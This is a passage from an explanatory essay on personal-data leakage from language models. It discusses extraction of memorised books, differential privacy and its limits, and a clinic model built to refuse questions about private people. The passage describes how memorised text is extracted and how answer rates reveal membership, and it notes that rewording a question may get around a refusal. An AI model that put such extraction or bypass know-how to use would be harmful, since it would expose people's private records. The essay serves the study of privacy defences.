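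For some texts, we can be nearly certain that a model saw them in training. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which is very high for exact wording. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage.

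Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely, and Cooper and colleagues extracted a nearly exact copy of the *Harry Potter* book by starting from its first few words. This kind of evidence does not depend on a membership score, and coincidence could not plausibly explain it.

Neither the review nor the book study establishes how exposed a patient is. Passages from famous books probably appear many times in web text, while a patient's record may appear only once. The book study does show that a large training set doesn't protect every text in it.

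### Why rare facts are the hardest case

A developer can limit what a model retains from any one record by training it with *differential privacy*. This is a mathematical guarantee that the outcome of training hardly depends on whether a particular record was included. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one record. For any possible set of outcomes *S*:

P(outcome in *S* | *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in *S* | *D*′) + δ

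Protection is stronger when ε, often called the privacy budget, is smaller, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping each training example's effect on the weights and adding random noise.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, has a differential privacy guarantee with ε at most 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, including one sequence can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. This limit applies, for example, to the chance that the model answers a question about a patient instead of declining.

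Suppose the clinic's model had the same guarantee and each patient's record filled one sequence. If the model would answer a question about a person 1% of the time without their record, it could answer at most 7.4% of the time with it. An answer could raise the chance that someone in the town is a patient to at most about 7%, instead of 48%. But the model would be nearly useless to the staff. To answer 90% of the time about patients, it would have to answer at least 12% of the time about the same people without their records, and those answers would be guesses. A model with this guarantee therefore cannot abstain on exactly the facts it has never seen.

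Repetition weakens the protection. If a person's details appear in three sequences, the limit rises from e² to e⁶, or about 400. *VaultGemma*'s developers could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Differential privacy therefore lets a model learn widely repeated facts while suppressing those that appear only once.

Vitaly Feldman proved a general version of this conflict in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). When data contain many rare groups, limiting memorisation lowers accuracy, most of all for the rarest groups. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) builds on this result. An example that appears once in the training data may represent cases common enough to matter or too rare to be worth learning. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two, so it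 must retain both to be accurate. These theorems are about accuracy, and abstaining earns no credit under that measure. In principle, a private model could avoid errors by declining questions about the rare facts it failed to retain.

Existing models trained with differential privacy seem to lose knowledge without learning to decline to answer. *VaultGemma* tested its model on about a million excerpts from the training data and detected no memorisation. The model scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, although differences in design and training data may explain part of the gap.

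Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products newer than its original training data. An automated check found support for 37.7% of the claims in the model's own articles about those products after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after differentially private fine-tuning with an ε of 8. The private models spread probability over more possible words, which makes false ones more likely. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. Ramesh and colleagues stress that the models made up replacements for facts they had failed to learn instead of leaving them out, so private training would still need to be combined with training to abstain.

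### Declining whether or not the model knows

A developer can separate the two aims by making the model decline private questions about private people whether or not it knows the answers. If the model refuses equally often for patients and for everyone else, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and a reply reveals nothing about membership. The label "abstain" then depends only on the type of question, so the developer can assign it without searching the training data or testing the model's knowledge.

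Refusals must look the same for people inside and outside the clinic's records. The training examples should include people from outside the records, and every refusal should use similar wording. Even rare lapses can expose someone. If the model answers 3% of questions about patients and 0.1% of questions about others, an answer raises the chance that a person in the town is a patient from 1% to 23%. The clinic should therefore compare refusal rates for the two groups before it gives anyone access.

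The model also has to recognise that a question is about a private person. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested models on people's names that resemble places, organisations or minerals, and some models identified them as people's names more consistently than others. Deciding who counts as private is harder. If the model treats every unfamiliar name as private and every familiar one as public, its refusals again depend on its training data. An outside criterion, such as holding public office, would avoid this. However, a private person may share a politician's name, and some information about politicians, such as their medical records, is also private.

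The rule would withhold some harmless answers, such as the birthday of a little-known musician. It would also leave the personal data in the weights. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that data stored this way can still be personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even though nobody can read the weights directly. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) bases its test on whether someone could recover a fact about an identifiable person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A refusal may not meet that test if rewording the question gets around it.

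The clinic could instead remove names and other identifying details before training, one of the protections Zhu and Yang suggest. If the removal is thorough, the model cannot link a prescription to a patient, so "abstain" is the right label for reasons of both accuracy and privacy. Staff would then have to look up individual patients in a records system that checks who is asking.
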